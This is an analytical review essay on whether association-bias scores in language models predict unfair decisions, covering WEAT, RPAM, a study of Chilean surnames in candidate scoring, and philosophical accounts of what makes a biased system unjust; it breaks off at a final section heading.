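Cabello and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that association bias and empirical fairness can be completely independent. They imagine northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners who share a language of seven words. Four of the words are the names of the groups, and people use them only as insults: northerners say "eastern", easterners say "western", westerners say "southern" and southerners say "northern". Everyone also uses the other three words, one positive, one negative and one neutral. Each person uses their four words equally often. A program has to label what they write as positive, negative or neutral.

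Suppose every text is a single word. A program trained on enough of these texts learns that all four group names are negative, so an association test would find it biased against every group. Yet it labels everyone's texts correctly, and its empirical fairness is perfect.

An engineer removes the bias against northerners by making "northern" equally probable in positive, negative and neutral texts, so the word no longer helps the program label them. Northerners gain nothing, because they never use the word and the program already labelled their texts correctly. But "northern" makes up a quarter of what southerners write. If the program labels a text as neutral when it has no information about it, its accuracy falls from 100% to 75% for southerners and stays at 100% for everyone else, which makes the program less fair to southerners.

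The harm depends on which label the program defaults to, which the paper does not specify. Half of all the texts are negative, so a program that defaulted to the most common label would still happen to label the southerners' insults correctly.

Equalising the word "northern" would help northerners if they used it differently from other people, for example as a neutral description of themselves. A program that had learned the word from southerners would mistake this use for an insult. Equalising the word would correct the mistake, although southerners would still be worse off. Cabello and colleagues define the In-Group Affinity Assumption as the general idea that members of a group use words for their own group more often than other people do, or in different ways. They argue that association bias can cause unfairness to a group's members only if this assumption is true.

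One paper argues that using words associated with a group usually doesn't show that a person belongs to it. The paper cites research in which the names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a Chinese social media user was a young woman. Other studies it cites found that Democrats on Twitter mentioned Trump and the Republican party more than Republicans did, and that children tweeted about college more than adults of college age did. The paper makes an exception for reclaimed slurs such as "queer", which members of the group use in their own way.

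These are selected examples, and nobody has counted how often the assumption holds. They also suggest that changing how a model represents a group affects users, but not necessarily the users the engineer had in mind. For example, a model that handled the names of male pop stars better would mainly benefit young women.

### Thirteen older models

The thought experiment shows only that the two can be independent, so Cabello and colleagues looked for a correlation in thirteen models from BERT's generation. They measured association bias with two versions of WEAT and with a third test, which compares how much an occupation raises the probability that the model fills a gap with "he" or "she". All three tests used the same 60 occupations but often gave different results for which models were most biased.

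To measure empirical fairness, they used sentences with a missing word that men and women had already filled in. They compared how well each model predicted the men's answers with how well it predicted the women's. One version of this comparison counted only the model's top prediction, and the other gave partial credit for ranking a person's answer highly.

The paper concludes that bias and fairness are uncorrelated. For instance, RoBERTa-base was among the most biased models on the gap-filling test but had the smallest fairness gap when partial credit counted. The paper deliberately reports only the sign of each correlation, but readers can calculate the size from the scores in its tables. If we ignore whether a bias or gap favours men or women, five of the six correlations between bias and the fairness gap are between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth, between a version of WEAT and the gap with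 partial credit, is 0.61, so the more biased models did tend to be less fair on that pair of measures.

One high value out of six could be chance. But thirteen models are too few to rule out a relationship, since a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.6. The fairness gaps were also small, at most 1.63 percentage points for the top guess, so there was little variation for any score to predict. The data are therefore much weaker evidence of independence than the paper's conclusion suggests.

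### Pronouns and hate speech

In an earlier study, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether association scores predict how well programs handle texts about different groups. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, deliberately made them more or less biased, and built them into programs that resolve pronouns or detect hate speech. They then compared each WEAT score with the program's gap in performance between groups.

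"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" compared hundreds of models in English and Spanish and found no consistent correlation between association scores and bias in how the models performed their tasks. The clearest positive correlation was for word2vec vectors in the pronoun task, where WEAT and the test sentences both used words for careers. Even that correlation disappeared with fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments that the word shares with others.

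Later work confirmed that overlap between the two tests affects how well their scores correlate. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) took its WEAT word lists from the application tests themselves. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even vectors with a WEAT score of 0 produced a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun program's accuracy score, so a WEAT score of 0 did not show that the program was unbiased.

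*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a different internal measure, which had correlated strongly with bias in applications when both were measured on the same data set. When the internal measure came from another data set, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a score from a standard word list predicts bias in a program that deals with other words.

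### Word ratings in July, surnames in August

Two studies from 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about newer models. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, July 2026) introduced the Relative Probability Association Metric and reported that it strongly predicts what models write. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) found that associations between surnames and social status did not reliably predict how models scored applicants.

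RPAM starts from the probability that a model will continue a prompt with a particular word. The prompt contains a target word t, and the test has a fixed list of attribute words. The association between t and an attribute v is

p(v, t) = exp z(v, t) / Σ exp z(u, t)

where z(v, t) is the model's raw score for v as the next word and the sum covers every attribute u on the list. This amounts to each attribute's share of the probability that the list as a whole receives. Suppose that after a prompt about "nurse", a model gives "she" a probability of 2% and "he" 1%, and the remaining 97% goes to other words. If the list contains only "she" and "he", their shares are 67% and 33%. To measure how pleasant a word is to the model, Hodel and colleagues subtract the average share of unpleasant words from the average share of pleasant ones.

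The researchers applied RPAM to three models and then gave each model a task. Mistral-7B-Instruct rated how pleasant 398 words were, and its ratings correlated with RPAM at 0.73. Mistral-7B and a version of GPT-2 classified film reviews as positive or negative. RPAM's agreement with their classifications, measured by F1, was 0.74 for Mistral-7B and 0.92 for GPT-2, where random guessing would score 0.5. The GPT-2 model had received extra training on reviews from the same collection.

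These are strong relationships, but human ratings from an old psychological study predicted Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers even better, with a correlation of 0.89. Most people and most models rate the same words as pleasant or unpleasant, so RPAM may have measured this shared knowledge rather than anything peculiar to the model.

Abdullah X tested surnames from Chile, where some family names are concentrated in the wealthy districts of Santiago. The study used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten that were rare but not elite. The rare names served as a control because elite surnames are often unusual, and a model might respond to rarity instead of status. To measure association, the study gave eight models only a surname and had them divide 100 points among levels of university prestige, then another 100 among types of secondary school. All eight models assigned more high-status points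 to elite surnames than to rare ones.

In the decision test, the models scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate's record stayed the same while the surname changed. The table shows the difference between elite and common surnames on both tests. The last column shows whether the study established that the effect on decisions was smaller than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction, a limit chosen in advance.

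| Model | Extra high-status points | Extra decision points | In standard deviations | Below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 | Yes |
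| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 | No |

Gemini made the strongest association of all the models, but its decisions hardly changed. Even when the models could answer that a surname was not enough to judge status, Gemini inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the others. It apparently did not use this association when it was given a candidate's record.

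The main correlation between association scores and effects on decisions was 0.201 across the eight models. This figure is very uncertain (95% interval roughly −0.6 to 0.8), and it becomes −0.19 if the effects on decisions are expressed in standard deviations. Across 80 combinations of a model and a pair of surnames, the correlation was 0.065. Low correlations were almost inevitable because the effects on decisions were so close to zero that there was little to predict. The study is good evidence that a strong association need not affect decisions, but much weaker evidence about whether, among models that do discriminate, association scores would identify those that discriminate most.

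The tasks also left the models little discretion. Most tasks specified how much weight to give each kind of evidence, so a capable model could nearly calculate the answer, and Gemini's ranking of the candidates matched the correct one almost perfectly. A set of tasks without explicit weights also showed no reliable advantage for elite surnames, but it still supplied the same evidence. The project did not run its planned checks with repeated runs and an English-language setting because it had exceeded its budget.

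Even an effect at the 0.10 limit could matter when few candidates succeed. If scores follow a normal distribution and the top 10% of candidates succeed, an advantage of 0.10 standard deviations raises a candidate's chance from 10% to about 12%. Qwen also gave the same candidates lower scores when any surname was visible. Scores fell by 2.7 points for elite names, 3.3 for common names and 5.8 for rare names. An audit comparing only elite and common names would have missed this overall penalty.

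### Whether the two studies conflict

| | Hodel and colleagues, July | Abdullah X, August |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B, GPT-2 | Eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Association measure | Probability of pleasant and unpleasant words | Points for high status, given a surname |
| Outcome | Ratings of words and film reviews | Scores for candidates with identical records |
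| Main result | Correlation of 0.73; F1 of 0.74 and 0.92 | Correlations of 0.201 and 0.065 |

The studies measured different outcomes, so both results can be right. When a model rates how pleasant "funeral" is, the question is mostly about the word's association with unpleasant things, so RPAM and the rating measure the same information. When a model scores a candidate's application, the surname is irrelevant and the record gives better grounds for a decision, so a model that rates funerals as unpleasant could easily still ignore surnames.

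Hodel and colleagues conclude that upstream measurements like theirs can predict a model's biased behaviour. Their experiments do not test this, because the tasks involved no decisions about people and most of the words and reviews were not about social groups. RPAM reproduced the directions of all ten WEAT results, including those about race and gender, but those results are also associations. A direct test would apply RPAM to the Chilean surnames in a model whose probabilities are available, such as Llama 4 Maverick, and compare the results with the model's scores for candidates with those surnames. Neither study measured empirical fairness, since neither compared how well the models serve different groups of users.

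### Models that disavow stereotypes

Other researchers have found associations that do predict what models choose. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first observed that GPT-4 did well on ordinary bias tests. When the text did not contain the answer to a question about two people, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. It also rejected crude statements, such as that women are bad managers.

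They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a word association test. In one version, each model gets a shuffled list of words, half about home and weddings, half about offices and careers, and has to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each word. The score is the share of home words given to Julia plus the share of career words given to Ben, minus one. If Julia gets three of seven home words and Ben gets six of seven career words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. A completely stereotyped answer scores 1 and an even split scores 0. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

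*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same method on seven models in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

A model that has to pick one of two names for "wedding" has little basis for choosing except the stereotype, so the test may partly measure whether it has learned the stereotype. Bai and colleagues say they do not necessarily want a model without such associations, because it might be unable to recognise stereotypes. They treat a high score as a reason to investigate further.

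To see whether the associations affected choices, researchers had models write short profiles of two people and then assign them roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. In a statistical model fitted to GPT-4's answers, each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped choice by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, a score of 1 would raise the probability from 50% to about 73%.

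But for this analysis, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its list of paired words was already in the context when it chose who should lead the workshops. It may have been staying consistent with that list, in which case the association test partly caused the result it seemed to predict. GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time. For example, it agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science.

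*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to medicine with ten models and 24 sets of words. Stronger associations again predicted stereotyped choices (p < 0.001). In one example, a model sorts words such as "confident" and "submissive" between Jeffery and Anna. It then writes profiles of them as surgeons and decides who should take the "confident" role in an operation and who the "submissive" one. Hospitals do not assign such roles, and the decision reuses two words from the association test. The result shows that models are fairly consistent about whom they associate with confidence, but it is weak evidence about how they would treat real patients or staff.

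Associations may matter most when a model has little else to base its choice on, which could explain both these results and the Chilean ones. When the model assigned roles, its only evidence of merit was profiles it had just made up, whereas the candidates in the Chilean study had full records. Semantic leakage also appears when a model guesses and the text gives no better basis for the guess. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found that when models predict a person's occupation, first names that the models represent as more feminine often raise the probability of jobs held mostly by women.

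No study described here varied the amount of evidence to test this explanation. A researcher could give models the same candidates with progressively less information about grades and experience, and see whether the surname's influence grew. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment had complete résumés and still preferred applicants with European American names, which is some reason to doubt the explanation. Even if it is right, it would not show that a screening program is fair, since many real applications are incomplete or nearly tied.

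### Different tests of the same association

Every trial in the psychologists' Implicit Association Test has a correct answer, unlike the task of sorting words between Julia and Ben. Cohen and Kincaid (2026) kept this feature in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*. They gave models a word such as "salary" and a choice between two pairings, such as "male and career" and "female and family". The correct choice for "salary" is the pairing that includes "career", even in trials where the pairings are "female and career" and "male and family". A model influenced by the stereotype should make more mistakes in those trials.

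Cohen and Kincaid first checked how often the models gave a usable answer, so that refusals would not count as mistakes. They then measured the drop in accuracy, which for careers and families was 8.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 80 trials of each kind, 8.6 points is about seven extra mistakes. For science and arts, the drops were 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1 points.

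GPT-5's result does not show that it lacks the association. People show such an association mainly by answering more slowly, even when they answer correctly, but this version of the test records only errors. A model that is good at the task can get every answer right whatever it associates with women. Cohen and Kincaid warn against reading a null result as proof of fairness.

Some models also score lower on the word association test when they reason before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) compared models with and without a reasoning step on fifteen stereotypes. With reasoning, the average score for Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1. Reasoning made no significant difference to the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama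 3.3. Jia and colleagues also found no significant reduction from reasoning in the DeepSeek models they compared.

Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not weaken those associations in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in the values that developers taught the models, which cover race and gender but not the word "cause". If so, the associations with race and gender may still be there, and reasoning may only keep them from affecting answers in tests that are recognisably sensitive. Apsel and Jones say that nobody yet knows how far changes in the score correspond to fairer outcomes in use. An auditor should at least test a system with the reasoning setting its users will have.

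A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether its answers will be biased. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions designed to reveal stereotypes and found that bias in the reasoning usually had a correlation below 0.6 with bias in the answers.

### Prompts compared with embeddings

Auditors who cannot inspect a commercial model's vectors often use prompts to estimate its associations. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, defend prompts as a proxy for what a model represents internally. They also distinguish where a bias is (internal or in outputs) from how openly the model expresses it (implicit or explicit). When a model is asked to sort words between the names Julia and Ben, its answers may reveal an implicit bias, but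 they are still outputs.

*Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) compared the bias in three older models' vectors with the bias in their responses to prompts, using seven categories of stereotypes about women. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, which is tuned to follow instructions, bias in the vectors had a correlation of 0.55 with bias in the stories the model completed. The correlation for BERT was 0.39, just short of statistical significance, and the results for the untuned version of Llama-2 were inconsistent.

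A correlation of 0.55 means that the vectors account for about 30% of the variation in the outputs, so neither measure can replace the other. Nuñez and Bloem associate instruction tuning with closer agreement between vectors and outputs, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of Llama models, each tested on only about 25 to 35 items, judging by the reported p-values. Tuning may also have made the model better at completing the stories, which would make its outputs easier to score without changing how well they reflected its vectors.

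Bai and colleagues reported that GPT-4's answers to their prompts predicted its decisions better than embeddings did. But the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, because GPT-4's own were not available. This makes the result unsurprising, and the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4's own embeddings would have predicted its decisions.

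## What makes a biased system an unjust one

Suppose a CV-screening program processed applications for nursing posts from 100 women, of whom 60 were qualified, and 100 men, of whom 30 were. In each group it shortlisted 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones, for a total of 56 women and 38 men. An auditor who compares error rates will find no bias. One who compares shortlisting rates will find a bias against men. One who checks what share of the shortlisted applicants were qualified will get 86% for women and 63% for men, and may conclude that the program was lenient towards men.

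All these figures are correct, but they don't show that the program wronged anybody. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) cites results by Kleinberg and colleagues to argue that no correction applied to a finished model can achieve parity on every measure at once. Somebody has to decide which differences matter and why.

Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that every judgement of bias relies on some idea of justice, such as equal treatment, proportional numbers, need or the repair of past wrongs. This is true of accusations, but not always of statistics, where "bias" can mean a departure from a known figure. Definitions can hide the difference between a statistical finding and an accusation. *Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry by Birhane (2026), uses the term for outcomes that are "unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate", so an auditor who has found a disparity can report "algorithmic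 bias" and leave readers to assume the injustice.

The missing premise can take several forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, that a person was treated worse than others, from non-comparative ones, that a person was not treated as they should have been. A man might complain that the program would have shortlisted a woman with his record. He might also complain that it ignored his ten years on a ward, a reasonable objection even if the program ignored everyone's experience. Some scholars count only comparative complaints as matters of fairness. Comparing women's results with men's can support a comparative complaint, but it would not reveal that a program treated all its applicants equally badly.

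A complaint that a system treats one group worse than another also needs a reason for comparing those groups. *Relative notions of fairness*, part of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, attributes the usual focus on race and gender to their history. Many societies have used them to exclude people from jobs, education, credit and housing all at once, whereas someone rejected by a single employer over some other trait can apply elsewhere.

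An essay presented at the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020) distinguishes two ways a decision can be connected to past injustice. First, it may compound an injustice that a particular person has already suffered, an idea the essay takes from the philosopher Deborah Hellman. A program would do this if it marked a woman down for lacking training that a college had refused her because of her sex. Second, it may help sustain patterns that undermine equal status and opportunity, for instance by keeping men out of nursing for another generation. The essay raises doubts about the first idea and defends the second. An auditor would have to look into an applicant's past to find the first kind of connection, and follow the effects of many decisions over time to find the second.

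### What papers on bias leave unstated

Researchers have often left out this premise. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed all the papers they could find on bias in language systems up to May 2020, 146 in total. Co-author Hal Daumé III had earlier objected to the claim that bias is meaning. The team recorded which problem each paper gave as its motivation and which problem its technique measured or reduced. A paper could count in several categories, and the table leaves out 20 surveys and general frameworks.

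| Problem | Papers motivated by it | Papers whose technique addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of jobs, credit and the like | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

The widest gap is in the first row. Many papers measured stereotypes in word vectors and justified the work by what might happen if someone used the vectors to filter résumés, but tested no such filter. Even papers with a clear motivation often failed to explain which behaviour was harmful, to whom and why. Blodgett and colleagues quote one that describes word vectors as "scaling up social injustice" without defining social injustice. About a third of the papers raised no apparent moral concern and treated bias as a performance problem.

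Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms matter in their own right, because language helps to keep some groups below others. In the United States, for example, descriptions of non-white speakers' language as deficient have helped to justify racial hierarchies. On this view, a system that always writes about nurses as women may do harm even if no employer uses it. Researchers who object to a system on these grounds should say so and defend the claim, preferably after asking the people affected how they experience such systems.

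Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025), in *Moving beyond harm*, checked whether practice had improved. They searched papers from 2022 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and found 207 about discriminatory behaviour by language systems. They drew a random sample of 50 and coded how each paper described the problem, its causes and the solutions. Only 22 of the 50 tried even once to explain their ethical claims, and this was by a generous standard, which accepted a sentence linking biases to "structural discrimination" although the paper defined neither term. Half the papers cited work from outside technology, and seven of these cited Blodgett and colleagues. In all but one of the 50, the main contribution was a technical solution or a way of measuring bias.

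The sample had 50 papers, so the share of all 207 that offered an explanation could plausibly be from about a third to a little over half. The archive leaves out conferences on the ethics of AI, where authors may give fuller explanations. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but reply that the field as a whole should not limit itself to what engineers can fix.

### Harm and injustice

The papers that did use moral terms mostly referred to harm. Schulz and colleagues think harm is the wrong idea to build on. They define discrimination as treating people differently in a way that is morally wrong, and argue that harm is neither sufficient nor necessary for it.

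Harm is not sufficient to make a biased system unjust, because people can be harmed without being wronged. Schulz and colleagues give the examples of someone who is legally punished and someone hit by a falling coconut. In hiring, a hospital that rejects a nursing applicant who has no licence leaves her worse off but does not wrong her.

Schulz and colleagues argue that injustice does not require harm, using the example of workers in Kenya who earned about $2 an hour removing toxic content for ChatGPT. They assume that this was good pay locally, so it is hard to argue that the workers suffered economically. Some may have suffered psychologically from what they read, and free therapy sessions might remove that harm. But even without it, Schulz and colleagues argue, the arrangement would be unjust because it grew out of colonial exploitation and an unfair distribution of opportunities.

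This example is less decisive than the coconut one. If harm means being worse off than one would be under fair terms, the workers were harmed after all. And the wrong may be exploitation, which can happen to people of any group, rather than discrimination.

Schulz and colleagues propose replacing harm with injustice as the central idea, using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's account of it. She defines a social structure as a network of positions and relations that people's practices create. A structure is unjust if those practices distort people's understanding of what is valuable, or if they organise people in ways that are "unjust/harmful/wrong", such as by distributing resources unfairly. The injustice is systemic when the structure reinforces itself and shapes people to fit it.

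In nursing, for example, schools and families could steer boys away from the job, a program trained on past appointments could rank men lower, hospitals could then hire fewer men, and the next version of the program would learn from those appointments. Nobody involved would need to dislike male nurses. An auditor who looked only for a prejudiced designer or a faulty data set would miss how these parts work together.

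However, the definition uses the words "unjust" and "harmful", so it cannot be used to determine which distributions are unjust, and it still depends on the idea of harm. Schulz and colleagues take their moral premise from a commitment to democracy, which they take to require equal rights and equal opportunities to participate. An auditor who relies on this premise has to show that the program reduces somebody's opportunities, and a description of the structure will not persuade someone who rejects the premise.

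It is also unclear who has done wrong when a structure is unjust. The blog post *Structural Injustice, and the Piacular* quotes the philosopher David Estlund, who asks how a social structure could be wrong, and not merely bad, apart from the wrongs that individuals commit. If it can't, calling a structure unjust partly means that unidentified people have acted wrongly. Either way, showing that a program belongs to an unjust structure does not settle whether the developer, the hospital or the government ought to change it.

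### An accurate face-recognition system

Schulz and colleagues test their proposal on face recognition. Many such systems made more mistakes with women and people of colour, and most of all with women of colour, so critics called for more varied training data. If developers followed this advice and a system became equally accurate for everyone, it would have what Cabello and colleagues call empirical fairness. Schulz and colleagues argue that it can still be discriminatory. If the police use it to control a minority, better accuracy makes that control more effective and may even increase the harm.

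Suppose a face recognition system wrongly flags one face in 1,000, whoever the face belongs to. If the police scan 100,000 faces in a poor district and 10,000 in a rich one of the same size, the system will wrongly flag 100 people in the first and 10 in the second. The system would pass an audit of error rates. Halving the error rate would halve both numbers, but the poor district would still have ten times as many mistakes and ten times as much surveillance of people whom the system identifies correctly.

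Schulz and colleagues go further and call these systems inherently unjust because they categorise people by facial features, including skin colour. This claim is harder to accept, since a phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with a stored image and need not sort anyone by race. The police example supports the narrower conclusion that equal accuracy does not make a use of the system just.

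An auditor might object that this leaves little to measure. Auditors can measure error rates on a test set, but no test of the software will reveal an oppressive structure, and Schulz and colleagues offer no measure or threshold. *Fairness Theatre* accepts part of this objection. It still evaluates systems with statistical metrics but does not claim that these metrics reveal structural injustice. It also cites the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's argument that even a fair distribution may matter little if the underlying relations of power stay the same.

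The objection is only partly right, because anyone with the police records could count the quantities used in the arithmetic above. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) proposes, as its title indicates, to measure the conditions behind group differences instead of relying on labels such as race or gender alone. An auditor of the nursing program could record which applicants had access to a training college or cared for relatives, and check whether the program penalised them for the results of those circumstances. Such data would show how burdens and opportunities are distributed. Deciding whether that distribution is unjust would still require moral judgement, as it does with error rates.

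*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) offers a more definite test. It compares a camera system that detects crimes in progress with a program that predicts crime from historical patterns. Both send police to the scene, make mistakes that fall more heavily on minorities, and operate in an unjust society, yet the predictive program seems less fair. The paper's explanation is that the program's data count as evidence only because of structural injustice, whereas a camera image of a robbery would be evidence in a just society too.

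An auditor could apply this test to each kind of information in a CV. A nursing licence would indicate competence even in a society that had always treated men and women equally. Being a woman helps to predict who becomes a nurse today, but if that is because of how schools and employers have treated people, it would not help in such a society. It is hard to know what that society would be like, and people who attribute the current share of women in nursing to women's nature will disagree about it with people who attribute that share to upbringing.

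The test's result also differs from Schulz and colleagues' judgement on face recognition. They condemn the system, but it passes the test because a correct match would be good evidence of identity in a just society. The test is about the quality of the evidence, while they object to what the police do with it. A system could be at fault in either way, so one that passes the test may still be used unjustly.

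### When accuracy and morality conflict

A model may accurately reflect an unequal world. In *The Bias Dilemma*, Deery and Bailey (2022) distinguish descriptive accuracy, how well a system represents what is there, from normative correctness, how well it fits what ought to be there. We want cameras to be accurate. Deery and Bailey imagine one called the iBlur that blurs anything morally objectionable. It would blur the face of a man robbing a shop, so the police would lack the evidence they need to hold him responsible.

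Some argue that language models can be descriptively right but normatively wrong. Word vectors that place "woman" near "homemaker" may accurately represent how people write, and for that very reason they reproduce sexism. Engineers then face a dilemma. The model may spread the bias if they leave it in, but removing it makes the model represent people's language less accurately, and people may lose information they could have used against the inequality. Image searches for "CEO" are a possible example. In 2018, women ran 5% of the 500 largest American companies, and Google later changed its results to include more women. The new results avoid one stereotype but could make the disparity harder to notice.

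Deery and Bailey have doubts about this example because the search results may never have been accurate. Their dilemma arises only when a model is accurate and its outputs are morally wrong because of that accuracy. If 85% of nurses are women and a model uses female pronouns for 95% of nurses, the dilemma arises only when someone proposes to lower the model's figure below 85%. Word vectors often exaggerate gender associations or distort them because of word frequency, so many of the biases that auditors find may not involve the dilemma.

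It also matters what a model is supposed to be accurate about. Deery and Bailey used Google Translate to translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back into English. The second sentence came back as "She is a nurse". They grant that "she" reflects how people usually write about nurses, but the translation is wrong about John's brother. A translation should be faithful to its source text, so the accurate translation here is also the unbiased one.

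Deery and Bailey think it is often best to leave the model alone and control the effects of bias in its outputs, much as Caliskan and colleagues had suggested in their 2016 draft. How much control is appropriate depends on the task. A speech-recognition program must transcribe "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave" when someone says it, but a chatbot must never give that answer when asked how obedient a wife should be. Image captioning falls between these cases. Many captions fit a photograph of a woman kitesurfing, so a developer can exclude the sexist ones without making the system less accurate.

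They compare this approach to orchestras that have musicians audition behind a screen, so that the panel's biases can't affect its decision. But the screen withholds information from the panel, so it is more like removing names from CVs than correcting a model's answers. The screen works because the sound of a violin reveals little about the player's gender, far less than a CV does. Like human feedback, controlling outputs affects only the kinds of answer that someone thinks to check.

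The information is also easier to preserve than the dilemma suggests, because researchers can keep the original vectors to study sexism in language while a hospital uses an altered copy. The two purposes still conflict when the same output has to serve both, as with the image search. They don't conflict in a hiring program, because nobody relies on its rankings to learn about inequality among nurses, and the information it would lose should not affect who gets the job.

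Deery and Bailey quote a harder case from the philosopher Rima Basu. Because of past discrimination, a person's skin colour may be a very good indicator that they are a member of staff rather than a guest, yet it is wrong to assume so on that basis. This evidence is suspect by the test in *Evidence Without Injustice* because it would not exist without the discrimination. The test explains why relying on the evidence is objectionable, but the belief may still be true, so the conflict Basu describes remains.

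### Wrongs of classification

A guest mistaken for a waiter may lose nothing, but many people would say that the mistake wronged him. Bastian (2024), in *Conceptual Injustice*, calls such wrongs conceptual injustices. They occur when someone wrongfully applies a concept to a person or wrongfully withholds it. A doctor commits one by telling a woman in severe pain from endometriosis that she is not ill.

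Misclassification is unjust only if it causes what the philosopher Jean Hampton called a moral injury. Denying that bananas are fruit, for example, wrongs nobody. In Bastian's version, a moral injury occurs when someone's moral entitlements, such as having their suffering taken seriously, are not recognised or not respected. This does not require tangible harm. A financial adviser who tries to steal from an elderly client and fails has still wronged him, even if the client never finds out. This is a clearer example of a wrong without harm than the case of the content moderators in Kenya.

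Bastian applies the account to an algorithm that predicts reoffending. John, an African American man, has been a model prisoner and has no intention of reoffending. The algorithm rates him high risk because of his demographic group, and the board relies on that rating and denies him early release. According to Bastian, the board has wrongfully included John in the concept "recidivist" and so denied him the fair and unbiased treatment he was entitled to.

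Two variations of the case separate this wrong from its consequences. In one, the board reaches the same conclusion, but a clerical error releases John anyway. Bastian holds that the board has still wronged him, though he has lost nothing. In the other, the board assesses John correctly, but a clerical error keeps him in prison, which is an injustice but not a conceptual one. An auditor who counted only releases would miss the conceptual injustice in the first case and wrongly find one in the second.

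The account does not require the algorithm to have any concepts. Bastian treats concepts as mental representations, and in this example they belong to the board members, who use the algorithm's number to decide how to think of John. People who relied on a language model could therefore commit conceptual injustice even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that its outputs are meaningless. Bastian also allows that institutions can commit conceptual injustice through their practices. A prison service that automatically refused release above a certain score would then be treating people as recidivists even if no official read their files.

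The account requires that someone apply a concept to a person, or wrongly fail to apply it. A table of vectors in which "nurse" is close to "woman" does not classify anyone. If a hospital used the vectors in a program that failed to recognise experienced male nurses as nurses, the account could apply. It could also apply to colleagues whose prototype of a nurse led them to treat a male nurse as a porter.

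The example of John is less straightforward than that of the woman in pain. She is ill, so the doctor's classification is false. John has not reoffended, but a high risk score states a probability, and good intentions do not make it false. The board seems to have wronged him by judging him by his group instead of his conduct, which Bastian explains by John's entitlement to fair and unbiased treatment. But the parties to such a case dispute whether the prediction was fair. Bastian's account identifies an additional way in which an unfair prediction can wrong someone, and relies on another theory to establish that the prediction was unfair.

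Other philosophers worry about which concepts people have available, rather than who falls under them. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, argues that language models suppress differences in how communities conceptualise the world and treat non-Western ways of knowing as inferior. Mollema calls the result "generative hermeneutical erasure", the gradual loss of a community's own means of making sense of its experience. For instance, a chatbot might describe every kind of healer as either a doctor or a nurse, and people who used it every day might start to do the same. Mollema's argument is conceptual. To show that the loss is happening, researchers would have to study how a community's language changed over years of using such systems, which a WEAT score between "nurse" and "woman" doesn't measure.

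### Measuring along a male–female axis

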